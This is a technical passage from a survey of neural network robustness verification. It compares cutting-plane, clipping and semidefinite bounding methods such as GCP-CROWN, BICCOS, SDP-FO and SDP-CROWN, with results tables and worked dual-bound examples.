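Ferrari and colleagues expected MN-BaB to help most on networks not trained for easy verification, since these have many unstable neurons and a single split helps little. They report up to 28% more certified accuracy on such networks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on four smaller CIFAR-10 networks, MN-BaB did no better than beta-CROWN. MN-BaB verified 42.5%, 46.0%, 35.0% and 49.0% of images, while beta-CROWN verified 44.0%, 46.0%, 41.5% and 50.5%. MN-BaB also took at least six times as long per image on three of the four networks.

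### Cuts from an integer-programming solver

GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from CPLEX, a commercial mixed-integer programming solver. Such solvers are slow on networks, but Zhang and colleagues noticed that they sometimes settle a property with almost no branching because their initial cuts are so strong. GCP-CROWN therefore uses CPLEX only to produce cuts, with branching disabled.

One cplex process per rival class generates cuts on the CPU. In parallel, branch and bound runs on the GPU and collects new cuts at each iteration. The cuts hold for the unsplit problem, so they also hold in every subproblem. If no cuts arrive, the method is the same as beta-CROWN. Because the cuts improve over time, GCP-CROWN works on the easiest subproblems first and leaves the hard ones until stronger cuts exist.

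On 39 hard properties from the 2021 competition's oval21 benchmark, which uses small CIFAR-10 networks, cplex supplied between 318 and 4,162 cuts per property. The cuts raised the bound before any branching by 0.51 on average, from −2.54, which was enough to prove four of the properties. Every cut contained an indicator, and almost all (65,301 of 65,647) involved more than one layer, so constraints confined to a single layer could not have expressed them.

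The next table gives results on the Base, Wide and Deep CIFAR-10 networks from the beta-CROWN experiments, with 100 properties each and a one-hour limit. Times are averages in seconds, with timeouts in brackets. The figures come from several papers and different hardware:

| Method | Cuts | Base | Wide | Deep | Branches, Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian decomposition, BaBSR | none | 808 (20%) | 506 (10%) | 266 (4%) | 195,480 |
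| Active Set, BaBSR | most violated per neuron | 382 (7%) | 166 (3%) | 190 (2%) | 12,005 |
| Beta-CROWN, FSB | none | 118 (3%) | 78 (2%) | 5.7 (0%) | 208,018 |
| Integer-programming solver | its own | 336 (3%) | 204 (0%) | 77 (0%) | 8,523 |
| GCP-CROWN, FSB | from cplex | 4.1 (0%) | 3.0 (0%) | 3.9 (0%) | 2,581 |

On the Base network, Active Set needed one-sixteenth as many branches as decomposition, but each branch took longer, so the average time only halved. GCP-CROWN reduced the number of branches and the average time further, and it was the first verifier to finish every property. Timeouts again inflate beta-CROWN's averages, which accounts for part of GCP-CROWN's advantage over it. On the Deep network, where neither method timed out, the gain was small and GCP-CROWN used more branches than beta-CROWN (111 against 41).

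The oval21 benchmark has 30 properties, of which at most 27 are provable. GCP-CROWN proved 23 within 720 seconds. The best competition tools in 2021 had proved 11, and MN-BaB proved 10. The paper's text gives 22 for GCP-CROWN, but the reported timeout rate fits 23.

### Cuts from proved subproblems

cplex doesn't scale to large networks. On image classifiers with between 5.4 million and over 30 million parameters, it could not solve even the first linear program in 200 seconds, so it produced no cuts at all. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, get cuts from branch and bound itself. Their method is called BICCOS.

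When branch and bound proves a subproblem, it has ruled out counterexamples with that combination of on and off neurons. Let P be the neurons that the subproblem fixed to on and N those it fixed to off. Inside the subproblem, every s in P is 1 and every s in N is 0, so the sum of s over P plus the sum of (1 − s) over N equals |P| + |N|. Anywhere else, at least one neuron differs and the sum is at most |P| + |N| − 1. Rearranging gives the conflict cut:

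Σ_P s − Σ_N s ≤ |P| − 1.

If the verifier proves the subproblem with neurons 1 and 3 both off, for example, the cut is s1 + s3 ≥ 1.

Such a cut is redundant in the tree that produced it, because every remaining subproblem differs from the proved one in at least one split and therefore satisfies the cut. The cut helps only if it is shortened or used in a different tree.

The network h shows the second case. Splitting neuron 1 first leaves both subproblems with a lower bound of −0.25. If a second tree splits neuron 2 first, then in the subproblem with z2 ≥ 0, neuron 2 returns x, and slope 1 for neuron 1 gives h ≥ x − x + 0.25 = 0.25, which verifies the subproblem. The resulting conflict cut is s2 ≤ 0. In the first tree, a multiplier of 1 on this cut gives neuron 2's indicator a coefficient of κ = 1, which makes the neuron's upper line flat at zero. The bounds of both open subproblems then rise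 to 0.25 without another split.

However, neuron 2 is on whenever x is positive, so s2 ≤ 0 is false for the network. A conflict cut holds for every possible counterexample, but not for every real state. A positive bound computed with conflict cuts still proves the property, because the excluded inputs belong to subproblems the verifier has already proved. But it isn't a lower bound on the network's minimum over the whole region, which would also have to account for the bounds of the proved subproblems.

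BICCOS shortens its cuts with a heuristic. It scores each split by how much the bound rose when the split was made, drops the low-scoring half of the splits whose multipliers are zero, and bounds the reduced problem again. If the bound is still positive, the smaller set of splits gives a stronger cut. BICCOS also merges pairs of cuts. For example, s1 + s2 ≤ 1 and s1 − s2 ≤ 0 imply that s1 is 0. Before the main search, it grows several shallow trees at once and shares their cuts, then keeps the tree it has expanded most often. The main search goes breadth first because subproblems near the root have few splits and so give cuts with few terms.

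GCP-CROWN's backward pass assumed that every indicator was free, so BICCOS makes one change to it. An indicator fixed by a split contributes its coefficient κ if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. All subproblems can then share one list of cuts.

### Results with and without cuts

Zhou, Brix and colleagues ran beta-CROWN, GCP-CROWN with cplex cuts, and BICCOS on the same machine. The table gives the share of properties or images verified. The "combined" version decides automatically whether to add cplex cuts and the search over several trees, and the last column is the share on which an attack failed:

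| Benchmark | No cuts | cplex cuts | Conflict cuts | Combined | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, adversarial training | 71.0% | 70.5% | 76.5% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small, mixed training | 42.5% | 47.5% | 47.0% | 48.5% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, larger, adversarial training | 47.5% | 49.0% | 52.0% | 54.5% | 65.0% |
| oval22 (small CIFAR-10 networks) | 66.7% | 83.3% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
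| CIFAR-100, 2024 competition | 59.5% | 59.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 84.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 2024 competition | 67.5% | 67.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 78.5% |

The CPLEX cuts helped most on the small oval22 networks, where CPLEX produced thousands per property. There were only about 90 to 170 conflict cuts per property, but they also worked on the large CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers. On the hard instances of one small CIFAR-10 network, conflict cuts reduced the average number of subproblems from about 63,800 to 18,600, and the combined version needed 9,900. On another network, the average rose from about 1,600 to 26,600. This may be partly because the methods with cuts also finish harder instances, which raises their average.

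### Clip-and-Verify

GCP-CROWN and BICCOS use their constraints to tighten the final output bound and leave the intermediate bounds unchanged. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) also uses linear constraints, but to tighten the intermediate bounds during branch and bound in alpha-beta-CROWN. It takes the constraints from the output bound and from splits, which bound propagation turns into inequalities on the input. If bound propagation has shown that f ≥ a·x + c, any counterexample must satisfy a·x + c ≤ 0, so the verifier can ignore the rest of the box; the same reasoning justifies conflict cuts.

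With one constraint, the best multiplier can be computed exactly, without gradient ascent. Suppose the verifier minimizes a·x + c over a box, subject to g·x + k ≤ 0. The dual is concave and piecewise linear in the multiplier β, with kinks only where some coefficient a_i + β·g_i is zero. Sorting the values −a_i/g_i and finding where the slope changes sign gives the optimum in O(n log n) time. With several constraints, the method optimizes one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and had similar accuracy.

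This exact version, called complete clipping, treats each selected neuron separately. A faster version, relaxed clipping, uses the constraints to shrink the input box once and then recomputes every intermediate bound over the smaller box.

The gains from clipping and from cuts largely add up. The counts of verified properties, from runs on one machine, were:

| Benchmark | Neither | Conflict cuts | Clipping | Both | Attack failed |
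|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

The conflict-cut counts are lower than the 26, 125 and 140 reported in the BICCOS paper, so differences of a few properties mean little. Clipping helped more than cuts on the large networks and less on oval22. On a small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, clipping left beta-CROWN's 45.5% unchanged, while cuts raised it to 48.5%.

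### When cuts do not repay their cost

Finding cuts takes time that beta-CROWN would spend on branching. GCP-CROWN takes a few seconds to call CPLEX and retrieve its cuts. In BICCOS, the search over several trees takes 2 to 10 seconds, and shortening the cuts adds 3 to 20 seconds over the course of a hard instance. On an easy property, this can take longer than beta-CROWN's whole proof. Zhou, Brix and colleagues warn that with a short time limit, the run may end before the cuts have saved as much time as they took to find.

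For large networks, calling CPLEX adds time without proving more properties. On CIFAR-100, GCP-CROWN proved the same 119 properties as beta-CROWN but took 19.3 seconds on average instead of 15.5. On TinyImageNet, it proved one fewer and was slower.

Cuts between neurons are also of little use on small problems. Zhang and colleagues left the benchmarks with few inputs out of their tests because splitting the input box works better there, and left out several sets of small fully connected networks because an integer-programming solver can handle those on its own.

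Clipping has the same trade-off on problems with few inputs. On a benchmark of neural controllers, complete clipping reduced the subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million and the total time from 115 to 84 seconds. On nn4sys, a set of networks for computer-systems tasks, it halved the subproblems but raised the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping removed fewer subproblems there but finished in 1,194 seconds. All three runs proved the same 194 properties.

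## Multipliers for quadratic constraints: first-order semidefinite bounds

Splits and cuts are linear constraints that the verifier adds to ReLUs it has already relaxed. Quadratic constraints, which may contain products of two variables, can describe a ReLU exactly. Multipliers on these constraints lead to semidefinite bounds, which can be much tighter than the LP bound before any branching but usually take far more computation.

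### A ReLU as a quadratic equation

The equation h = max(z, 0) holds exactly when

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h·(h − z) = 0.

The inequalities keep h at or above both 0 and z, and the equation forces it to equal one of them. The bounds l ≤ z ≤ u can also be written as the quadratic constraint (z − l)·(z − u) ≤ 0.

Consider a small network with two inputs in [−1, 1]:

f = −ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The true minimum of f is −2, at (1, 0). Both ReLUs have inputs between −2 and 2, so each has the upper line 0.5·z + 1. The triangle relaxation gives f ≥ −x1 − 2, and the LP bound is −3.

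Now keep the two ReLU equations and price each at 0.7. Price x1² ≤ 1 at 0.85 and x2² ≤ 1 at 0.35. With s = h1 + h2 and d = h1 − h2, the objective becomes

−s + 0.35·s² − 0.7·s·x1 + 0.85·x1² + 0.35·(d − x2)² − 1.2.

Its minimum over all real numbers is about −2.41, which by weak duality is a lower bound on f. The best multipliers give almost the same bound, −(1 + √2).

### What "semidefinite" means

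With quadratic terms, a bad choice of multipliers can make the bound useless in a new way. If the multiplier on x1² ≤ 1 were 0 instead of 0.85, setting s = x1 = t and d = x2 would reduce the Lagrangian to −t − 0.35·t² − 0.35, which falls without limit as t grows, so the bound would be −∞.

A quadratic function can avoid this only if its symmetric matrix of coefficients A is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀ·A·v ≥ 0 for every vector v. Equivalently, A has no negative eigenvalues, where an eigenvalue is a number e with A·v = e·v for some nonzero v. For example, the matrix of x² + 2a·x·y + y² has eigenvalues 1 + a and 1 − a, so the function is never negative when −1 ≤ a ≤ 1.

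A semidefinite program optimizes a linear objective under linear constraints and the condition that a matrix is positive semidefinite. Finding the best multipliers for the quadratic constraints is such a program. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the same relaxation without using multipliers. The relaxation replaces every product of two variables with a matrix entry, then drops the requirement that the matrix have rank one, which had forced the entries to equal those products.

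### SDP-FO: an eigenvalue in place of a constraint

General solvers for semidefinite programs use interior-point methods, whose memory grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) estimates that these methods would need about 10 petabytes for a network with 10,000 activations. The paper's method, SDP-FO, uses only gradient steps.

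Let y be the vector of all N inputs and hidden outputs, rescaled with the intermediate bounds so that each entry lies in [−1, 1]. For fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian is c + g·y + ½·yᵀ·H·y. With v = (1, y), this equals c + ½·vᵀ·M·v, where M is a symmetric matrix built from g and H.

The squared length of v is at most N + 1, because it has N + 1 entries between −1 and 1. Moreover, vᵀ·M·v is never less than the smallest eigenvalue of M times that squared length. Adding a price κ_i ≥ 0 on each constraint v_i² ≤ 1 gives

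f ≥ c − ½·Σκ_i + ½·(N + 1)·min(0, smallest eigenvalue of M + diag(κ)).

Dathathri and colleagues bound a maximum from above, so their signs are reversed. The formula gives a valid bound even when the matrix is not positive semidefinite, because a negative eigenvalue only subtracts a penalty. The multipliers on inequalities must be nonnegative, so the optimizer can clip them at zero after each step. As with the earlier duals, stopping the optimizer at any step therefore still gives a valid bound.

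With 10,000 activations, an eigenvalue of −0.001 lowers the bound by 5. The multipliers κ reduce this penalty early in the run, although an optimal solution exists in which all but the first are zero. SDP-FO initializes κ in closed form and the other multipliers at zero, which reproduces the interval bound on the output layer.

### Finding the eigenvalue without the matrix

Each gradient step needs the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue. SDP-FO approximates it with the Lanczos algorithm, which uses the matrix only through matrix-vector products. Automatic differentiation computes each product from the Lagrangian, with roughly twice the computation of an ordinary forward and backward pass through the network. Memory therefore grows only linearly with the number of activations.

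The Lanczos approximation isn't safe for the final bound. It evaluates vᵀ·A·v for a unit vector v, and that value is never below the true smallest eigenvalue of A, so any error makes the penalty too small and the bound too optimistic. On one CIFAR-10 network, the resulting bounds were off by 0.14 on average.

Dathathri and colleagues therefore compute the reported bound with a full eigendecomposition, which finds all the eigenvalues directly. This took 5 minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for a Lanczos run, and 2 hours on an image generator. The full decomposition also has to store the matrix, which takes about 0.8 GB for 10,000 activations in 64-bit arithmetic, so the linear memory use applies only to the search.

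### What SDP-FO verified

The experiments used networks trained without any regard for verification. The smaller convolutional network has about 10,000 activations and the larger one about 20,000. The last two columns give the share of test images that each method verified:

| Network | Radius | Attack failed | Linear program | SDP-FO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, adversarial training | 0.1 | 93.4% | 26.6% | 91.0% |
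| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial training | 0.1 | 95.2% | 0.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, mixed training | 2/255 | 53.0% | 5.8% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional, adversarial training | 2/255 | 64.0% | 2.2% | 32.8% |

The linear program is a weak baseline here. Wang and colleagues later ran plain CROWN on the two CIFAR-10 networks and verified 23.5% and 21.5% of images. A linear program with the same intermediate bounds can't be looser than CROWN, so the one in the table probably used looser intermediate bounds.

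Intermediate bounds also mattered for SDP-FO. On the fully connected network, replacing interval bounds with CROWN bounds raised the share of examples it verified from 83.0% to 91.2%. On ten examples from that network, SDP-FO's bounds were on average 0.10 looser than an interior-point solver's, while the solver's bounds were 0.80 away from the best attack's value. So most of the gap between SDP-FO's bounds and the attack came from looseness in the relaxation or weakness in the attack.

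SDP-FO can also verify quadratic properties directly. Dathathri and colleagues bounded the squared reconstruction error of an image generator when its internal code changes. They could verify half the test cases at a radius of about 0.5, compared with 0.01 for interval arithmetic.

The method took up to 150,000 gradient steps and 3 hours per property on one GPU for the convolutional networks. The bounds also loosened as networks grew, which Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge as the main limit on scaling.

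### Products that the relaxation leaves out

The standard semidefinite relaxation is sometimes no better than the triangle relaxation. For the network h(x) = r1 − r2 + 0.25, where both ReLUs take the same input x, it gives −0.25, the same as the LP bound, because none of its constraints multiplies r1 by r2.

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, study a tighter version, the doubly non-negative relaxation, which also requires the product of any two nonnegative quantities to be nonnegative. Here r1 and r2 − x are both nonnegative, so r1·(r2 − x) ≥ 0, and similarly r2·(r1 − x) ≥ 0. Pricing these two inequalities and the two ReLU equations at K turns the objective into

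r1 − r2 + 0.25 + K·(r1 − r2)²,

whose minimum is 0.25 − 1/(4K). Any K above 1 proves the property, and the bound approaches the true minimum of 0.25 as K grows.

On random networks with two inputs and at most a few dozen neurons, this relaxation was exact in all but two instances, while the standard one loosened as the networks got wider and deeper. But the solver in *(DNN)^2* works on a nonconvex form of the problem and can stop at a local optimum. The value there isn't a valid bound until a separate search certifies it, which currently requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original. Whether the relaxation stays tight on larger, trained networks is unknown.

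### Beta-CROWN against SDP-FO

The seven networks on which Wang and colleagues ran beta-CROWN with and without β came from the SDP-FO paper, so the results can be set beside SDP-FO's. The radius was 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. "Wider margin" marks networks trained against perturbations of 4.4/255, about twice the size used for the others:

| Network | CROWN | SDP-FO | Beta-CROWN | Attack failed |
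|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, adversarial | 1.0% | 43.4% | 70.5% (21 s) | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, larger, adversarial | 21.5% | 32.8% | 46.5% (32 s) | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, larger, adversarial, wider margin | 43.5% | 46.0% | 54.0% (12 s) | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small, adversarial | 35.5% | 39.6% | 44.0% (5.8 s) | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, small, adversarial, wider margin | 41.5% | 40.0% | 46.0% (5.6 s) | 49.5% |
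| CIFAR-10, small, mixed | 23.5% | 39.6% | 41.5% (50 s) | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, small, mixed, wider margin | 38.0% | 47.8% | 50.5% (5.9 s) | 57.5% |

SDP-FO took more than 20 hours per image, so beta-CROWN was over a thousand times faster on every network. The SDP-FO figures come from its original paper, which used different sets of images (100 or 500, compared with 200 for beta-CROWN), so gaps of two or three points mean little. The difference in images probably also explains the row in which CROWN beats SDP-FO.

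A direct comparison of the bounds is more convincing. On 100 images for each of two networks, beta-CROWN's bound was tighter every time and took 3 minutes on average instead of 178 minutes.

This result ranks the two verifiers but not their relaxations. Beta-CROWN solves a loose relaxation on many subproblems, while SDP-FO solves a tight one once. In the same comparison, the triangle linear program without branching was much looser than SDP-FO. Wang and colleagues report that SDP-FO sometimes failed to converge, so its results may understate what its relaxation can prove. For perturbations that change each pixel independently, the evidence favours using GPU time for branching.

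### When the inputs fill a ball

The ranking changes when the inputs vary within a Euclidean ball, which limits the sum of the squared pixel changes. A backward pass uses the ball only in its last step. It builds its lines from l and u, so the lines must hold on the whole box around the ball.

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, keep the backward pass and its slopes but recompute the constant term for the ball. Suppose the pass needs a lower bound on Σ c_i·ReLU(z_i), and the z_i lie in a ball with centre ẑ and radius ρ. For any coefficients g and any λ > 0,

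Σ c_i·ReLU(z_i) ≥ g·z − ½·[λ·(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ],
φ_i = min(c_i − g_i − λ·ẑ_i, g_i + λ·ẑ_i, 0).

The paper derives this from a semidefinite relaxation, but a single Lagrange multiplier is enough. Adding the constraint ‖z − ẑ‖² ≤ ρ² to the objective with multiplier λ/2 splits the minimization into one problem per neuron. Each problem's objective is one parabola for positive z_i and another for negative z_i, and φ_i²/(2λ) is the depth of the lower one.

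For −ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) on the unit ball around zero, the usual upper lines give the lower bound −0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 − 1, whose minimum over the ball is −1.71. With g = (−0.5, −0.5), both φ_i are −0.5, and the best λ is 0.71. This raises the constant from −1 to −0.71 and the bound from −1.71 to −1.41, which is the true minimum.

For a ball centred at zero, the constant improves by at most a factor of √n for n neurons. The paper later says "at least", which contradicts its own theorem.

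SDP-CROWN adds one λ per layer, while a full semidefinite relaxation has on the order of n² variables for a layer of n neurons. It optimizes λ and the slopes together for 300 Adam steps. For hidden layers, it bounds the values with a ball whose radius is the input radius multiplied by each weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The printed formula for the ball's centre multiplies the weight matrices but leaves out the ReLUs, which must be a slip, because the resulting ball can miss the network's real values. The centre should be the network's values at the central input.

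### SDP-CROWN's results

Chiu, Chen and colleagues retrained all their networks to have small spectral norms. They included a simple baseline that multiplies the norms together to limit how much the output can change, which takes about a second or less. The table shows verified shares of 200 images, with average times per image. The neuron counts include input pixels and outputs:

| Network (neurons) | Radius | Attack failed | Norm product | Alpha-CROWN | Beta-CROWN | SDP-CROWN |
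|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (994) | 1.0 | 54% | 29% | 1.5% | 36% (302 s) | 32.5% (2.5 s) |
| MNIST, small convolutional (5,598) | 0.3 | 84.5% | 77.5% | 0% | 16% (257 s) | 81.5% (12 s) |
| CIFAR-10, medium convolutional (15,876) | 24/255 | 59.5% | 33% | 0% | 3% (193 s) | 49.5% (16 s) |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional (65,546) | 8/255 | 72.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 5% (289 s) | 63.5% (73 s) |

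On the convolutional networks, even the norm product beat branch and bound by a wide margin. On the smallest network, however, beta-CROWN verified slightly more than SDP-CROWN, GCP-CROWN reached 41%, and a full semidefinite solver reached 53% in about 18 minutes per image. That solver was too slow for the other networks.

### Networks with large weights

These networks suit SDP-CROWN because the ball around each hidden layer stays small. If a weight matrix scales one direction by 10 and another by 0.1, the image of a unit ball is a thin ellipse, but the ball enclosing it extends 10 in every direction.

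In their 2026 paper on affine-image propagation, Chiu and colleagues keep the thin shape by describing each layer's values as the weight matrix applied to the previous layer's ellipsoid. For the bound to be valid, a multiplier must then be at least as large as the biggest eigenvalue of a matrix with a row for every neuron in the previous layer. Instead of computing that eigenvalue, the method uses an upper limit on it, the largest row sum of absolute values, and optimizes a rescaling of the rows and columns to tighten this limit. In convolutional layers most entries are zero, so a GPU can compute the sums quickly. The method also optimizes the coefficients g freely instead of taking them from alpha-CROWN.

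On networks trained without limits on their norms, with 150 seconds per image for the branching methods, the verified shares were:

| Network | Radius | Attack failed | Beta-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine image | With branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, ordinary training | 0.15 | 98% | 29.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, small, adversarial training | 0.25 | 98.5% | 2.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
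| CIFAR-10, small, adversarial training | 32/255 | 63.5% | 12.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |

The norm product verified nothing on these networks. On the CIFAR-10 network, the original SDP-CROWN did worse than beta-CROWN, while the affine-image version took 25 seconds per image without branching and 49 with it. The branching version gives each split a multiplier β, as beta-CROWN does, but does the slow row-sum computation only once, before the first split.

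## Why the methods reach the same linear-programming bound, and when they pass it

Splits, cuts and quadratic constraints give a verifier information that the triangle relaxation of ReLU lacks. Without them, alpha-CROWN's slopes, Dvijotham and colleagues' multipliers and the multipliers of Lagrangian decomposition are different ways to parameterize what is essentially one dual problem, so the best bound each can reach is normally the LP bound. Whether a method falls short of that bound or passes it depends mostly on the intermediate bounds.

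### Translating slopes into multipliers

For an unstable neuron whose output h has positive weight w in the backward pass, the multipliers on h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z add up to w, and the slope is the multiplier on h ≥ z divided by w, as in the Wong–Kolter derivation. Wang and colleagues use this relation to convert between multipliers and slopes in both directions.

In the two-input example, both unstable neurons have weight 1 and best slope 0.25. For each of them, the variables translate as follows:

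| Method | Variable | In terms of the slope | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-CROWN | slope | α | 0.25 |
| Linear program | multiplier on h ≥ z | α·w | 0.25 |
| Linear program | multiplier on h ≥ 0 | (1 − α)·w | 0.75 |
| Wong–Kolter dual network | ν | −α·w | −0.25 |
| Lagrangian decomposition | ρ | −α·w | −0.25 |
| Dvijotham and colleagues' dual | multiplier on the linear equation | −α·w | −0.25 |
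| Dvijotham and colleagues' dual | multiplier on the ReLU equation | −w | −1 |

In a network with several hidden layers, w is the coefficient that the backward pass carries back from the later layers, so it varies with their slopes. The multiplier of a first-layer neuron is, up to sign, a sum over all paths from that neuron to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights and slopes. One backward pass therefore computes the multipliers from the slopes.

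Converting multipliers to slopes takes one division per neuron, α = ρ/ρ̂, where ρ̂ is the next layer's multiplier passed back through the weights. The quotient can fall outside [0, 1], as with the multiplier −1.2 in the decomposition example, and then no valid slope corresponds to the multiplier.

### Why the best slopes attain the LP bound

Every choice of slopes corresponds to admissible multipliers, so by weak duality no slopes can give a tighter bound than the LP. Wang and colleagues show that some slopes reach the LP bound. They convert an LP solver's optimal multipliers to slopes and prove that a backward pass with those slopes returns the solver's dual value, which equals the LP bound by strong duality.

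Strong duality holds here because any slopes in [0, 1] give a feasible point of the dual, and for linear programs it can fail only if the program and its dual are both infeasible. Salman and colleagues prove it for curved relaxations too, as long as the upper and lower curves have bounded slope between l and u. The square root violates this condition at zero, where its slope is infinite. Salman and colleagues call the resulting limit a barrier because neither the primal relaxation nor its duals can pass it.

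Converting multipliers to slopes is less safe because it assumes that no neuron has positive multipliers on both its upper line and a lower line. Both can be positive only at z = l or z = u. Adding the two constraints then amounts to putting a multiplier on the limit z ≥ l or z ≤ u, and a backward pass has no variable for that multiplier.

This does not loosen the bound if the relaxation of the earlier layers already keeps z between l and u. Limits from interval arithmetic or backward passes satisfy this condition, because the linear program bounds z at least as tightly as they do. Equality then follows one layer at a time. A neuron with negative weight takes the value on its upper line, and one with positive weight contributes w·max(z, 0), the largest value of w·α·z over all slopes α. The linear program is thus a minimum over z of a maximum over α. The expression is linear in each when the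 other is fixed, so the minimum and maximum can be swapped. With that layer's slopes fixed, the same problem remains with one layer fewer.

### Limits that the relaxation does not imply

A mixed-integer solver can find tighter limits than these, and then the formulations give different bounds. Let r1 and r2 be two ReLUs that both receive x in [−1, 1], and let a neuron in the next layer receive z = r1 − r2 + 1. Then z is always 1, so the output ReLU(z) − 0.75 is always 0.25, but the triangle relaxations allow any z from 0.5 to 1.5.

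With the exact limits [1, 1], the neuron is stable, so a backward pass replaces ReLU(z) with z. The best slopes give z ≥ 0.5 and an output bound of −0.25. Wang and colleagues' linear program also gives −0.25, because it treats a stable neuron as the equation h = z and puts no limits on z. Salman and colleagues' program keeps l ≤ z ≤ u for every neuron, including stable ones, which forces z ≥ 1 and gives 0.25. Lagrangian decomposition and Dvijotham and colleagues' dual also reach 0.25, because they minimize over each neuron's range.

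At an unstable neuron, the triangle relaxation implies the limits on the neuron's input, so both linear programs enforce them, but the backward pass does not. For example, suppose the neuron receives z = r1 − r2 + 0.5·y, with a second input y in [−1, 1], and the output is −ReLU(z). The exact limits on z are ±0.5, and both linear programs give a lower bound of −0.5 on the output. The best backward pass gives −0.75, because the upper line keeps rising beyond z = 0.5 and the relaxation lets z reach 1.

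Wang and colleagues' claim that the equality holds for any fixed limits is therefore slightly too strong. The exception can occur in practice, because they computed some limits for their small fully connected MNIST networks with a mixed-integer solver and found that this helped. A multiplier on the limit, of the same form as β, would close the gap.

### How ascent on slopes can get stuck

A dual bound is concave in its multipliers but generally not in the slopes, because slopes from different layers multiply each other. A network with one input in [−1, 1] shows how this can stop the ascent:

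f = ReLU(2·ReLU(x) − 1) − 0.5·x.

Neurons that are always on can carry x to the output. The true minimum is −0.25, at x = 0.5. With slope α1 for the inner ReLU and α2 for the outer one, a backward pass gives

f ≥ (2·α1·α2 − 0.5)·x − α2,

so the bound is −|2·α1·α2 − 0.5| − α2. Slopes (1, 0.25) reach −0.25, which is also the LP bound.

Gradient ascent cannot leave the slopes (0, 0), where the bound is −0.5. The derivative with respect to α1 there is 2·α2 = 0. The derivative with respect to α2 is 2·α1 − 1 = −1, so clipping keeps α2 at zero. CROWN's rule starts the ascent at (1, 1), where the derivatives are −2 and −3. A plain gradient step of size 0.5 followed by clipping lands exactly on (0, 0), and the bound stays at −0.5 however long the ascent runs. With a step size of 0.1, three steps lead to about (0.57, 0.21), where the bound is −0.47 and both derivatives are positive, so the ascent can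 continue.

In terms of the multipliers m1 = 2·α1·α2 and m2 = α2, the same bound is −|m1 − 0.5| − m2, which is concave. Starting from (0, 0), raising m1 twice as fast as m2 improves the bound immediately. Gradient ascent on the slopes cannot make this move, because while α2 is zero, no weight reaches the inner neuron and α1 has no effect on the bound. But α1 still determines the derivative with respect to α2, so resetting α1 to 1 would let the ascent continue.

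### A nonconvex search that escapes its traps

Bunel, Hinder and colleagues (2020), in *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems*, analyse a similar trap and prove that an algorithm can always escape it. Their variables are not slopes. They place each neuron's output at a fraction θ of the way from its lower curve to its upper curve:

h = (1 − θ)·lower(z) + θ·upper(z), with θ between 0 and 1.

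One forward pass computes every value in the relaxed network from an input and a set of fractions θ. Projected gradient descent adjusts the input and θ to minimize the output. If every θ is zero, the relaxed ReLU network matches the original network, and the search is an ordinary gradient-based attack. The gradients with respect to the layers' values also serve as Lagrange multipliers, so each iteration yields a valid lower bound.

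The problem is no longer convex, but it has the same global minimum as the convex relaxation. False local minima can occur only where the lower and upper curves meet, which for a triangle means z = l or z = u. There, θ does not change the output, but it changes the gradient, as α1 did above. Resetting θ at these neurons, working back from the output, fixes this and takes about as long as one gradient computation.

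A more elaborate version of this remedy gets within ε of the optimum after at most C/ε³ + 1 gradient computations. The constant C depends on the problem and can be enormous for deep networks. The proof also assumes smooth curves, but the ReLU's lower edge has a kink. Nobody appears to have proved the corresponding result for slopes.

In the experiments, the simple version without resets was enough. Bunel and colleagues ran it on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, starting every θ at 0.5, and compared it with Dvijotham and colleagues' solver. The bounds are upper bounds on the attacker's objective, so smaller is better:

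| ReLU network | Bound, Dvijotham and colleagues | Bound, nonconvex | Iterations, Dvijotham and colleagues | Iterations, nonconvex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hidden units | 13.7 | 5.68 | 384 | 18 |
| 8,308 hidden units | 544 | 434.9 | 500 | 9 |
| 46,912 hidden units | 1.6 million | 1.5 million | 284 | 5 |

Both solvers have the same optimum, so they differ in how fast they converge. In a measurement on a network of the largest size with smooth activations, no neuron reached either end of its range. The bounds on the larger networks are far too loose to verify anything, so the experiment supports the optimization method but not its usefulness for certification.

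### Tuning the intermediate bounds

The LP bound treats the intermediate bounds as fixed, but Xu and colleagues pointed out that a backward pass does not have to. Each intermediate bound l or u comes from a backward pass with its own slopes, so the final bound also depends on those slopes, and gradient ascent can tune them all together. An LP solver cannot do this within one program, because the upper line u·(z − l)/(u − l) would make the program nonlinear if l and u were variables.

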